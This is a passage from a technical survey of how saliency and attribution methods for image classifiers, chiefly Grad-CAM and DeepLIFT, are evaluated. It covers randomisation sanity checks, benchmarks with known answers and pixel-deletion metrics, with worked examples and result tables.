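Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise a more serious problem. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers' activations unchanged, and strong activations tend to stay influential whatever the weights above them. Suppose that a linear head receives activations of 10 and 1 and draws both of its weights at random from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The first activation then contributes more to the logit, in absolute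 terms, with probability

(2/π) · arctan(10) ≈ 0.94

A correct explanation of this random head would usually highlight the same unit as a correct explanation of a trained head. Some similarity between the maps is therefore expected even from a correct method, but nobody knows how much.

Binder and colleagues also show that uninformative maps can do extremely well on the test. If each pixel's attribution is independent noise, the maps before and after randomisation will have almost nothing in common. Ranking methods by how much their maps change therefore favours noisy methods. Binder and colleagues accept the test for detecting gross failures but reject it for choosing between methods.

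Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two fixes in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first averages the maps over noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which reduces the effect of random speckle. The second replaces the similarity measure with a check of whether the map becomes more complex when the whole network is randomised at once. It assumes that a random network's map should be less orderly than a trained one's. This avoids having to decide how similar two maps should be, but the assumption may not suit every method. For example, an enlarged Grad-CAM map has few independent values, so its complexity can increase only a little.

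### Scores after full randomisation

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports scores for both Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT. It compares maps from trained networks with maps from copies in which every convolutional and fully connected layer is random, averaged over 565 ImageNet photographs. The normalisation layers in ResNet-50 kept their trained values. The rank correlations use absolute scores, and the paper leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticisms. A value close to zero means that the map changed completely:

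| Method | VGG16, rank | VGG16, HOG | ResNet-50, rank | ResNet-50, HOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.072 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.180 | 0.129 | −0.502 | 0.151 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.216 | 0.340 | 0.224 | 0.351 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.277 | 0.424 |
| LRP-ε | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.250 | 0.393 |
| LIME | 0.257 | 0.864 | 0 | 0 |

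LRP-ε is a version of LRP that adds a small constant to stabilise its divisions. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that computes its coefficients from positive derivatives only. LIME estimates the importance of whole patches by hiding them in different combinations.

The LIME scores show that the similarity measures can be misleading. LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels. The edges of these patches do not depend on the network, which accounts for the HOG similarity of 0.864 on VGG16. On ResNet-50, the random network's output did not depend on the patches, so LIME's map was uniform. The paper assigns this map a similarity of zero by convention, which looks like the best possible score in the table.

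Grad-CAM's average correlations with the original map are close to zero, but the individual correlations can still be strong. If the random class weights come from a distribution symmetric about zero, each set of weights is as likely as the same set with all signs reversed, which reverses the sign of the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU. A correlation of 0.8 with the original map is then as likely as one of −0.8, and the average is zero however strong the individual correlations are. The final ReLU makes this argument only approximate. Grad-CAM++ lacks this symmetry because it discards negative derivatives, which may be why its correlation on ResNet-50 can average −0.502. Randomisation did change that map, but in a way that is predictable from the original.

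DeepLIFT's scores are higher, between 0.2 and 0.35, and much of the remaining similarity may come from the image. At the pixels, each contribution is C = m·(x − x⁰), where m is the multiplier, and the trained and the random network share the second factor. Taking logarithms gives

log|C| = log|m| + log|x − x⁰|

If the multipliers in the two networks are unrelated to each other and to the image, and vary equally widely, the correlation between the two sets of log|C| is

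Vₓ / (Vₓ + Vₘ)

where Vₓ is the variance of log|x − x⁰| and Vₘ is the variance of log|m|. A Vₓ one quarter the size of Vₘ is enough for a correlation of 0.2, even if no trace of the original multipliers remains. Integrated Gradients also multiplies by the difference from the reference, and its scores are similar to DeepLIFT's. The raw gradient has no such factor, and its scores are lower in both networks.

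### DeepLIFT when only the head is random

*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) used a milder test on VGG16, randomising only the last three layers (the head) and keeping the trained weights in the thirteen convolutional layers. It reports HOG similarity, signed rank correlation and SSIM. Lower values mean more dependence on the weights, although the arrows in the published table point the other way.

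| Method | HOG | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.716 |
| Gradient × input | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| Raw gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| Deconvolution | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |

Deconvolution, a close relative of Guided Backpropagation, also failed Sixt and colleagues' tests. Here its HOG similarity and rank correlation are almost 1, so replacing the entire head barely changed its maps. Yet its SSIM is lower than DeepLIFT's. Deconvolution would seem more dependent on the weights than DeepLIFT if judged by SSIM alone, so an SSIM of 0.716 is weak evidence against DeepLIFT.

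Multiplying by the pixel values does not seem to explain DeepLIFT's rank correlation, which stayed at 0.274, because gradient × input also multiplies by them and its correlation fell to 0.082. DeepLIFT seems to retain somewhat more of the original map when the head changes, though the reason is unclear. It is still far more sensitive to the change than Deconvolution, whose map hardly changes.

### Comparing calculations instead of maps

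Two different calculations can produce similar maps, because a map adds up everything that arrives at a pixel by any route. *Playing the Network Backward* therefore compares the routes. It treats a backward pass as a random walk from the logit towards the image, in which the attribution rule determines the probability of each step. This gives a probability for every path through the network. If P and Q are the path probabilities in two networks, the Hellinger distance between them is

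H = √(1 − Σ √(P(path) · Q(path)))

where the sum runs over all paths. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no path in common.

The paper calculates this distance for the gradient and for a common form of LRP, but not for DeepLIFT or Grad-CAM. For both, the distance rose sharply with the first randomised layer and then levelled off near the value for two independently randomised networks. For the gradient, that value is about 0.94 on VGG16 and ResNet-50. It is below 1 because some paths end early at inactive units that the two networks share. After full randomisation, the LRP maps on VGG16 had changed far less than the calculation that produced them, keeping a rank correlation of 0.299 and a HOG similarity of 0.535 with the original maps.

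This helps to locate the failure, but the paper accepts that a map that hides the change is still unsuitable for debugging, since users see the map and not the paths. Across images, the distance was almost unrelated to how much the maps had changed, with rank correlations between −0.19 and 0.19.

The distance can also be too sensitive to be informative. For LRP on VGG16, it was 1.000 between two photographs of the same class in the same trained network, so it could not rise further when the weights became random. The gradient version is more informative, because two photographs of the same class were 0.513 apart on VGG16, well below the value for random networks. The distance also depends only on how likely the walk is to take each path, not on how much relevance the path carries.

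### How a wrong map can pass

Rank correlation compares the maps from before and after randomisation pixel by pixel, so rearranging the pixels of both maps in the same way doesn't change it. A program that flipped every Grad-CAM map left to right would therefore get the same rank correlation as Grad-CAM, while highlighting the wrong side of the image. Random noise generated from the network's weights would also pass the test, since new weights would produce new noise.

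For the same reason, the test doesn't detect Grad-CAM's known errors. Randomising the head changes the coefficients, but the new map can still credit positions that the head doesn't use. Sixt and colleagues also cite Viering and colleagues (2019), who changed Grad-CAM's explanations at will by slightly modifying the network's architecture. Passing the randomisation test doesn't rule out such manipulation.

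DeepLIFT's result has the same limit. Mixing positive and negative relevance keeps the attributions dependent on the later layers, but it doesn't show that the reference was sensible or that the Rescale rule divided the credit correctly. For min(3, 1), the rule uses the network's actual weights and still gives all the credit to the smaller input.

A failure is more informative, though its importance depends on the map's purpose. Sixt and colleagues suggest that a map of low-level features may be adequate for detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local texture is predictive and the whole brain is affected. Such a map could direct a radiologist to abnormal tissue, but it could not explain why the network gave one diagnosis rather than another, because the layers that determined the diagnosis had almost no influence on the map.

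## Tests on models and data where the right answer is known

A map can pass the randomisation tests and still highlight the wrong part of the image. To detect this, researchers need a model or dataset for which they know at least part of the correct answer. In such tests, Grad-CAM repeatedly assigns importance to regions the network cannot use, while methods that multiply each activation by its own gradient do not. There is less evidence on DeepLIFT. It did well at finding patterns planted in simulated DNA, but the image tests did not include it, so its performance on them can only be inferred from its rules.

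### Grids of photographs

Rao and colleagues began with an existing test, the grid pointing game. They arranged four photographs from different ImageNet classes in a 2 × 2 grid, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. Each method then explained the logit of one of the four classes, and its score was

L = (positive attribution in the right photograph) / (positive attribution in the whole grid)

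A perfect attribution map scores 1, and a uniform one scores 0.25. The first tests covered VGG19 and ResNet152, larger relatives of VGG16 and ResNet-50, at the pixels, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. Later tests repeated the comparison at every depth for several methods in seven networks.

At the input pixels, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients placed positive scores outside the right photograph almost as often as inside it. Both improved steadily at deeper layers, and at the last layer they localised about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did badly everywhere except near the last layer. At VGG19's input pixels, it highlighted edges in all four photographs, and its median score was below that of a uniform map. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over gradient × input therefore comes from the layer at which people normally use it.

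The agreement at the last layer is informative only for VGG19. In ResNet152, that layer feeds global average pooling and a linear layer, so Grad-CAM and gradient × activation summed over channels must give the same positive scores. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT must also give those scores if their reference at that layer is all zeros.

The grid is also a flawed test of faithfulness, because all four photographs feed into every logit. In one grid, two photographs showed different breeds of dog, and the features of one dog affected the logit for the other's breed. A map that highlights both dogs scores badly even though it may be right.

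### Disconnecting the photographs

Rao and colleagues built DiFull to remove this ambiguity. Each photograph has its own classification head, and all connections to that head from the other three photographs are set to zero. The convolutional layers also process each photograph separately. The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, so the test shows whether a method highlights anything that looks like the class or only what the head used.

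Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the same class, even though the classification head was connected to only one of them. This happens, for example, when the head averages over the top-left quarter of the grid and then applies a weight w_k to each channel. If the whole grid has Z positions, the derivative for channel k is 4w_k/Z in that quarter and zero elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages this derivative over the whole grid and gets w_k/Z, the same coefficient as for an ordinary head connected to all four photographs, so it produces the same map. If the two photographs of the same class activate their features equally, the connected one cannot receive more than half of the credit.

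Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients scored almost perfectly at every layer. This was guaranteed because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. The small losses came from enlarging coarse maps, which spread some attribution across the borders between photographs.

Whether a method passes DiFull can also depend on how the network is built. Rao and colleagues inserted a linear layer that both adds and subtracts the sum of the disconnected activations, which leaves the network's output unchanged. But the version of LRP that follows only positive contributions then moved almost all its credit to the disconnected photographs.

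### What this implies for DeepLIFT

Rao and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT, but under its rules a connection with a weight of zero has a multiplier of zero. On DiFull, DeepLIFT would therefore give the disconnected photographs no credit at any layer, whatever the biases or reference.

The extra layer with cancelling copies would not fool the Rescale rule either, because that rule gives both copies the same multiplier. It could fool RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative terms differently. Take

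y = ReLU(p + s − s)

with p = 1, s = 3 and a reference of zeros. The positive terms add up to 4 and the negative ones to −3. RevealCancel assigns 2.5 to the positive terms and −1.5 to the negative ones. Of the 2.5, p receives a quarter, or 0.625, and s receives 1.875. After subtracting 1.5, s still has 0.375, more than a third of the output, although changing s would never change y.

The pixel results on ordinary grids are harder to apply to DeepLIFT, because it equals gradient × input only in ReLU networks without biases and with a reference of zeros, and VGG19 and ResNet152 both have biases. *Playing the Network Backward* reports DeepLIFT's score in the ordinary pointing game, which checks whether a map's highest value falls on the labelled object. DeepLIFT scored 0.727, compared with 0.556 for the raw gradient, 0.604 to 0.635 for Integrated Gradients and up to 0.789 for SmoothGrad. This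 suggests that DeepLIFT's pixel maps locate objects better than the results for its relatives imply. However, the pointing game is not a test with a known answer, because the network may have used something other than the object.

### Smoothing finished maps

Rao and colleagues blurred a single finished map with a Gaussian filter, which takes much less computation than SmoothGrad. On VGG19, Integrated Gradients computed at the pixels and given a wide blur localised better than Grad-CAM computed at the last layer, even though Integrated Gradients was explaining the whole network.

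A small example shows why blurring can help so much. Suppose the scores are 3, −2, 3, −2 inside the right photograph and 2, −2, 2, −2 outside it. The localisation score counts only positive values, so it is 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6. Averaging each pair of neighbours gives 0.5 inside and 0 outside, which raises the localisation score to 1. The original scores already contained this information, but contributions of opposite sign hid it. Rao and colleagues give a similar explanation for gradient × input. In a piecewise linear network, the gradient × input scores add up to the logit, apart from the biases, so a local sum estimates how much a neighbourhood contributed.

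They also checked whether the blurred maps did well on the same images as Grad-CAM. The table gives the rank correlation between localisation scores at the pixels and Grad-CAM's scores at the last layer, for images 448 pixels wide:

| Filter width in pixels | Integrated Gradients, VGG19 | Integrated Gradients, ResNet152 | Gradient × input, VGG19 | Gradient × input, ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
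| No blur | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 17 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 65 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 129 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 257 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

A correlation of 0.78 means the two methods tended to succeed and fail on the same images. It does not measure how similar the maps were, and methods can agree because they share an error. On DiFull, blurring lowered the scores slightly because it spread some attribution across the borders into photographs that could not affect the head's output.

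Blurring hardly helped gradient × input on ResNet152. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which ResNets have and the standard VGG19 lacks. They tested a VGG19 with batch normalisation and again found no systematic improvement from blurring.

Their explanation is that batch normalisation centres its inputs around zero, so whether a feature counts for or against the class depends on a bias that gradient × input leaves out. Suppose a unit subtracts the average value of 4 from its input x. At x = 3 it outputs −1, but gradient × input assigns +3 to x because it omits the bias of −4. Blurring cannot recover the correct sign because the scores being averaged no longer contain it.

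Integrated Gradients measures change from a reference, so constant biases cancel. Its correlation with Grad-CAM did rise on ResNet152. DeepLIFT also measures differences from a reference, and in the example it would correctly assign −1 with a reference of x = 4. Blurring might therefore help DeepLIFT in networks with batch normalisation, but Rao and colleagues' results do not show whether it does.

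### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

DiFull changes the network's head after training. Taimeskhanov and colleagues instead trained a network that could never use part of its input. They had already proved that Grad-CAM should make errors in a simpler network.

Their theorem covers a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max pooling and a linear head. The head's weights for the lower half of the feature maps are zero. All other weights are random, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. If there are V filters and V is greater than 20, Grad-CAM's expected score at position p is at least

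((V − 20)/√V) · √(n/(16π)) · (τ²/Z) · ‖m‖

Here Z and n are the numbers of positions before and after pooling, and m is the image patch beneath p. The bound is positive wherever that patch is not completely black, including in the half that the head does not use.

The result depends on Grad-CAM's final ReLU. The random weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so the score before the ReLU averages zero across random networks at every position. The ReLU sets negative scores to zero, which makes the average positive. In any one random network, a position in the unseen half has about an even chance of staying blank.

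Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend using a single linear layer by pointing out that most classifiers since ResNet have one. But a ResNet averages each feature map before that layer, which gives every position in a channel the same weight. The layer therefore cannot ignore half of the image, so the theorem does not apply to ResNet.

For the trained network, they modified VGG16 so that its last feature maps had 14 × 14 positions, and permanently set the head's weights for the bottom nine rows to zero. The filters behind the remaining five rows reach all of the image except a strip at the bottom, which they call the dead zone. This strip is 54 pixels high and covers 24% of the image. The network's top five guesses included the right class for 87.0% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the zeroed weights.

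They then made 200 test images with an animal in the visible part and another of the same class in or near the dead zone. Half were composites of two photographs, and the other half came from an image generator asked for one animal stacked on another. For each map Λ, they measured

μ = ‖Λ in the dead zone‖ / ‖Λ‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The ideal value is 0, and a uniform map scores √0.24, or 0.49:

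| Method | Composite photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.216 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| Score-CAM | 0.199 | 0.185 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.210 | 0.208 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.517 | 0.558 |
| HiResCAM | 0.000 | 0.000 |

A value of 0.227 means that the dead zone holds about 5% of the map's sum of squares, not that it receives 22.7% of the total credit. However, the measure counts only the bottom quarter of the image, while the head ignores nine of the fourteen rows of feature vectors. The measure would therefore miss any credit Grad-CAM gave to unused feature vectors above the dead zone.

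Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM compute their coefficients without gradients, by rerunning the network with the image masked or channels switched off. They made the same mistake because they still give each channel one coefficient for the whole image. HiResCAM avoids it by using a separate gradient at each position, as in the two-position example earlier. DeepLIFT would also score zero at this layer, since its multipliers for the ignored activations are zero.

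HiResCAM's map can still mislead when it is laid over the photograph. It left the bottom 61% of the image blank, although only the bottom 24% was hidden from the network. The map correctly identifies the unused feature vectors, but pixels between those two boundaries can affect the logit through feature vectors higher up.

### Birds with removable parts

These tests only check whether a method credits something irrelevant. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) set out to test whether the relevant parts get the right amount of credit. They rendered 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species, each defined by its combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. They could remove any part and render the bird again. The training images included birds with missing parts, so the pictures with parts removed resembled what the networks were trained on.

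They summed each map's scores within each part and measured three things, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Completeness:** whether the highlighted parts are enough to identify the species, with a penalty for highlighting parts or background objects that hardly affect the logit.
- **Correctness:** whether the map ranks the parts in the same order as the drop in the logit when each one is removed. A score of 0.5 means no correlation.
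- **Contrastivity:** whether explanations for two other species highlight the parts that the bird shares with each.

They tested Grad-CAM and gradient × input but not DeepLIFT:

| Network | Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| VGG16 | Gradient × input | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| VGG16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
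| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50 | Gradient × input | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50 without biases | Integrated Gradients | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

The last row is effectively a DeepLIFT result, because Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule both reduce to gradient × input when the network has no biases and the reference is all zeros. DeepLIFT's scores in that row would be higher than Grad-CAM's on the ordinary ResNet-50, but the two rows are for different networks.

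Grad-CAM did much better on VGG16 than on ResNet-50, the opposite of what the proofs about their heads might suggest. A correctness score of 0.75 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.5, and 0.55 corresponds to only 0.1. The proof for ResNet-50 guarantees that Grad-CAM correctly scores the last layer's feature vectors, but it doesn't show which parts of the bird those vectors came from, and a coarse map cannot easily separate a beak from the eyes beside it. Hesse and colleagues also suggest that poor localisation and small parts may explain why Grad-CAM misses parts. Summing the scores within each part adds another bias, since a smooth map will tend to give large wings higher totals than small eyes.

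Every method had low correctness scores, but the standard used to score them is only an approximation. Hesse and colleagues remove one part at a time, which assumes that the parts act separately. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing just one may barely change the logit. DeepLIFT might split the credit between them, as it did between the two inputs of the saturated network earlier, and its correctness score would fall. The completeness measure handles this better because it counts any set of parts that is sufficient to identify the species.

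### Patterns planted in DNA

DeepLIFT's developers tested an early version of the method on DNA sequences with planted patterns. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) trained a network to recognise sequences that contained both GATA and CAGATG. In their example, DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns, while gradient × input missed GATA.

For the 2017 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues ran a more thorough test. They generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of the short patterns, or motifs, to which the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1's, a quarter only TAL1's, and a quarter neither. They trained one network on the three tasks of detecting GATA1's motif, TAL1's motif, and the two together.

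In this setup, a good attribution method should give TAL1's motif high scores for the TAL1 task and low scores for the GATA1 task. It should score strong matches to the motif higher than weak ones. For the joint task, it should assign importance to both motifs and score each one higher when the other is present.

Gradient × input scores jumped once a match reached a certain strength, then hardly differed between strong and very strong matches. The method could therefore score a weak match too highly if it had just passed the threshold. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients scores rose more gradually.

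The joint task revealed a weakness in the Rescale rule. An output that requires both motifs resembles the minimum of two numbers, and Rescale gives all the credit for a minimum to one input. Rescale, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients all sometimes gave TAL1's motif a score of zero or less, even when a strong match was present and the network's output depended on it. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. The result therefore supports the version of DeepLIFT that uses RevealCancel in that layer, rather than the Rescale rule that Captum provides.

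Researchers know which motifs they planted, but not what the network learned from them. In the 2016 experiment, most classification errors occurred when one of the motifs appeared by chance in the random background. In the later test, Shrikumar and colleagues accounted for such chance matches by scoring every strong match in a sequence, planted or not. They did not compare DeepLIFT with Grad-CAM in either experiment.

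### Networks built to mislead Grad-CAM

Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, altered VGG16 so that Grad-CAM would show whatever they wanted. They added one channel to the last convolutional layer and filled it with very large activations in the shape of the desired map. They gave this channel large weights in the head, so that its Grad-CAM coefficient was much larger than all the others, and adjusted the biases to cancel its effect on the output.

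A single formula captures the trick:

y = 2·A₁ + 100·A₂ − 10,000

If A₂ is 100 for every image, the last two terms cancel and the logit is 2·A₁. But the logit's derivative with respect to A₂ is 100, so A₂ adds 10,000 to the Grad-CAM map, while A₁ adds only 2·A₁.

In one altered version of the network, Grad-CAM displayed a smiley face for every photograph. This version's accuracy on ImageNet was 71.594%, compared with 71.592% for the original, a difference due to rounding. In another version, Grad-CAM highlighted a small smiley sticker whenever one appeared in the photograph. That version otherwise behaved normally, so a user who looked only at ordinary images would have no reason to suspect anything.

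HiResCAM would also wrongly highlight the smiley face, because the gradient and the activation are both large. DeepLIFT would not if its reference were an ordinary image. The extra channel has the same activations on the input and the reference, so the difference is zero and the channel contributes nothing. But with a reference of zeros at the hidden layer, DeepLIFT would credit the channel just as Grad-CAM does.

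For the sticker, Viering and colleagues instead sent the new channel through a sawtooth function, which rises steeply and then drops back, so its slope is large but its output never exceeds 0.01. Grad-CAM uses the slope, but DeepLIFT uses the actual change in output, so DeepLIFT's contributions through that function could add up to no more than 0.01. DeepLIFT is still not immune to manipulation, since its scores can also differ between networks that compute the same function.

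### How far constructed models resemble ordinary ones

Viering and colleagues say that Grad-CAM has proved useful for normally trained networks, and that their manipulations change the architecture in ways that someone inspecting the code might notice. They also say it is hard to rule out that ordinary training could produce a network on which Grad-CAM fails. Their experiments don't measure how often that happens.

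The masked VGG16 is closer to normal use, because it learned from ordinary photographs and lost only a few points of accuracy. But its head is still an extreme case, since an ordinary VGG16 uses every position and only weights some more than others. Grad-CAM's error on an ordinary VGG16 should therefore depend on how uneven those weights are.

DiFull is also artificial in that it processes each photograph separately, so Rao and colleagues tried a milder version called DiPart. Its convolutional layers process the whole grid as usual, and only the heads are separate. Information can leak across the borders between photographs, but the results were very similar to DiFull's.

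Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured body parts in their synthetic bird images, and found that the networks learned to ignore them and the results hardly changed. But the networks were also trained on images of birds with missing parts, which most real classifiers are not. This may make them treat the parts more independently than an ordinary classifier would, which would make the removal test look more accurate than it is elsewhere.

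*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses busier scenes, with circles, squares and triangles placed on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Many of the shapes are very small, which makes the test hard for coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's. The paper treats the whole shape as the correct answer, assuming that nothing else in the picture helps classify it. Leaving out the background seems reasonable, but including all of the inside of a filled shape seems less so. A network could tell a square from a circle by its corners alone, and a faithful map would then leave most of the square blank.

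## Tests that remove or keep the highlighted pixels

For most trained networks, nobody knows the correct attribution, so researchers remove or keep the pixels that an attribution map highlights and measure how the output changes. DeepLIFT scores better than Grad-CAM on some of these tests and worse on others. The ranking depends on choices that have little to do with the network, such as how many pixels researchers remove at a time and what they replace them with.

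### Deletion, insertion and Average Drop

Deletion removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the probability curve, and a smaller area is better because it means the probability fell sooner. Insertion starts from a black or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. Pixel flipping is an older name for deletion, and tests under that name often track the logit instead of the probability.

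Suppose an image has four patches, and the class probability is 1 whenever patch A or patch B is visible and 0 otherwise. Patches C and D have no effect. One map ranks the patches A, B, C, D, and another ranks them A, C, B, D:

| Patches removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, A B C D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Deletion, A C B D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
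| Insertion, A B C D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Insertion, A C B D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

The second map ranks a useless patch above B. This worsens its deletion score but not its insertion score, because A alone is enough to restore the class.

Average Drop and Increase in Confidence edit each image only once. One rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the image by it, which darkens the low-scoring pixels. If the class probability is Y on the original image and O on the darkened one, the drop is

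max(0, Y − O) / Y

Average Drop is the mean percentage fall in the predicted probability when the network sees only the highlighted pixels, with a rise counted as zero. Increase in Confidence is the percentage of images for which the probability rises. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6 on one image and rises from 0.5 to 0.6 on another, Average Drop is 12.5% (the mean of 25% and 0%) and Increase in Confidence is 50%.

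An uninformative map can do very well on Average Drop. For example, a map that scores 1 everywhere except at one pixel darkens only that pixel, so the probability hardly changes. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues left both measures out of their comparison because other researchers had reported a flaw in them.

### Combining DeepLIFT with Grad-CAM

Jung and Oh relied partly on these measures to test LIFT-CAM, which they introduced in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*. LIFT-CAM runs DeepLIFT from the logit back to the last convolutional layer, with a reference of zeros at that layer, and adds up the contributions within each channel:

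α_k = Σ_p C_k(p) = Σ_p m_k(p) · A_k(p)

These sums replace Grad-CAM's averaged gradients, and the rest of the calculation is the same.

The link to Shapley values comes from treating the channels as players. A channel is either present with all its activations or absent with all of them set to zero, and the players share the resulting change in the logit. In a linear head, a channel always adds the same amount, whichever channels joined before it, so α_k is exactly its Shapley value. In VGG16 it is only an approximation. Jung and Oh compared the coefficients with Shapley values estimated from 10,000 random orders of the channels, using 500 images from each of three datasets. The third was COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. The average cosine similarities were:

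| Method | ImageNet | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 0.404 | 0.441 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 0.888 | 0.908 |
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 0.918 | 0.924 |

LIFT-CAM needs only one backward pass, while Ablation-CAM reruns the head once for every channel. Grad-CAM's low values are less of a problem than they look, because its coefficients measure the effect of one unit of activation rather than of a whole channel. At a layer just before global average pooling, these coefficients are w_k/Z and give an exact map. The Shapley value there is w_k times the channel's mean activation.

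The main results use VGG16 and 1,000 images from each dataset. Average Drop in Deletion is measured after darkening the high-scoring pixels instead of the low-scoring ones, so a larger drop is better.

| Measure (%) | Method | ImageNet | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in Confidence, higher is better | Grad-CAM | 24.0 | 32.7 | 31.9 |
| | LIFT-CAM | 25.2 | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| Average Drop, lower is better | Grad-CAM | 31.89 | 30.73 | 30.74 |
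| | LIFT-CAM | 29.15 | 17.15 | 18.65 |
| Average Drop in Deletion, higher is better | Grad-CAM | 30.60 | 17.43 | 25.66 |
| | LIFT-CAM | 32.95 | 20.09 | 26.34 |

LIFT-CAM was better in all nine comparisons. It also improved the ImageNet insertion score from 0.443 to 0.471 and the deletion score from 0.089 to 0.087. Its most striking gain was in Average Drop on VOC, where Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM did almost as well, at 17.20 and 17.49. The coefficients of those two methods were even less similar to Shapley values than Grad-CAM's, so a low Average Drop doesn't require accurate coefficients.

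A more controlled comparison varied only the precision of the Shapley value estimates. Average Drop on VOC fell from 22.93 with one random order of the channels to 16.71 with a hundred, so better estimates of each channel's share improved the maps by this measure.

### What one coefficient per channel loses

In the earlier two-position example, one channel has activations of (2, 2), and the head uses only the left one, with a weight of 1. DeepLIFT correctly assigns (2, 0). LIFT-CAM adds these contributions to get a coefficient of 2, then multiplies both activations by it, giving a map of (4, 4). Grad-CAM's map was (1, 1), which looks the same after rescaling. Any coefficient c, even the channel's exact Shapley value, would produce (2c, 2c).

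LIFT-CAM also counts the activations twice, once in the coefficient and again in the map. This causes errors even where Grad-CAM is exact. Suppose two channels feed global average pooling, each with a weight of 1, and have activations of (4, 0) and (0, 2). The logit is 3, with 2 from the left position and 1 from the right. Grad-CAM gives (2, 1). LIFT-CAM gives (8, 2), even though its coefficients, 2 and 1, are the correct Shapley values.

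One can fix this by adding DeepLIFT's contributions over the channels at each position, without multiplying by the activations again. This gives (2, 0) in the first example and (2, 1) in the second. LIFT-CAM's results are therefore evidence that DeepLIFT can estimate how much each channel matters, but they don't test DeepLIFT's own maps.

### Pixel flipping in 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* tests those maps directly. It applies DeepLIFT's Rescale rule at the pixels and Grad-CAM at the last convolutional block, on 565 ImageNet photographs. Each step replaces about 1% of the image with a mean value. The first two scores are the average logit over the first 5% and the first 20% of the process. A third score, called selectivity, ranks squares of 39 × 39 pixels by their total attribution, removes them whole, and takes the area under the full curve. Lower is better for all three:

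| Network | Method | First 5% | First 20% | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | DeepLIFT | 13.05 | 9.32 | 6.049 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 16.36 | 12.47 | 5.640 |
| VGG16 | Raw gradient | 14.47 | 10.96 | 6.470 |
| ResNet-50 | DeepLIFT | 5.97 | 5.29 | 4.515 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 6.42 | 6.15 | 4.344 |
| ResNet-50 | Raw gradient | 6.33 | 5.91 | 5.027 |

In both networks, DeepLIFT did better than Grad-CAM on pixel flipping and worse on selectivity, although the 95% confidence intervals for ResNet-50's selectivity scores overlap. The results probably reversed because the two tests remove pieces of different sizes. DeepLIFT's top pixels are scattered, so removing the first few per cent leaves specks all over the object. Grad-CAM's top pixels form a solid blob, and removing part of it leaves the rest of the object intact. Specks can disrupt a network wherever they fall, which would give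 DeepLIFT an advantage on pixel flipping unrelated to the quality of its ranking.

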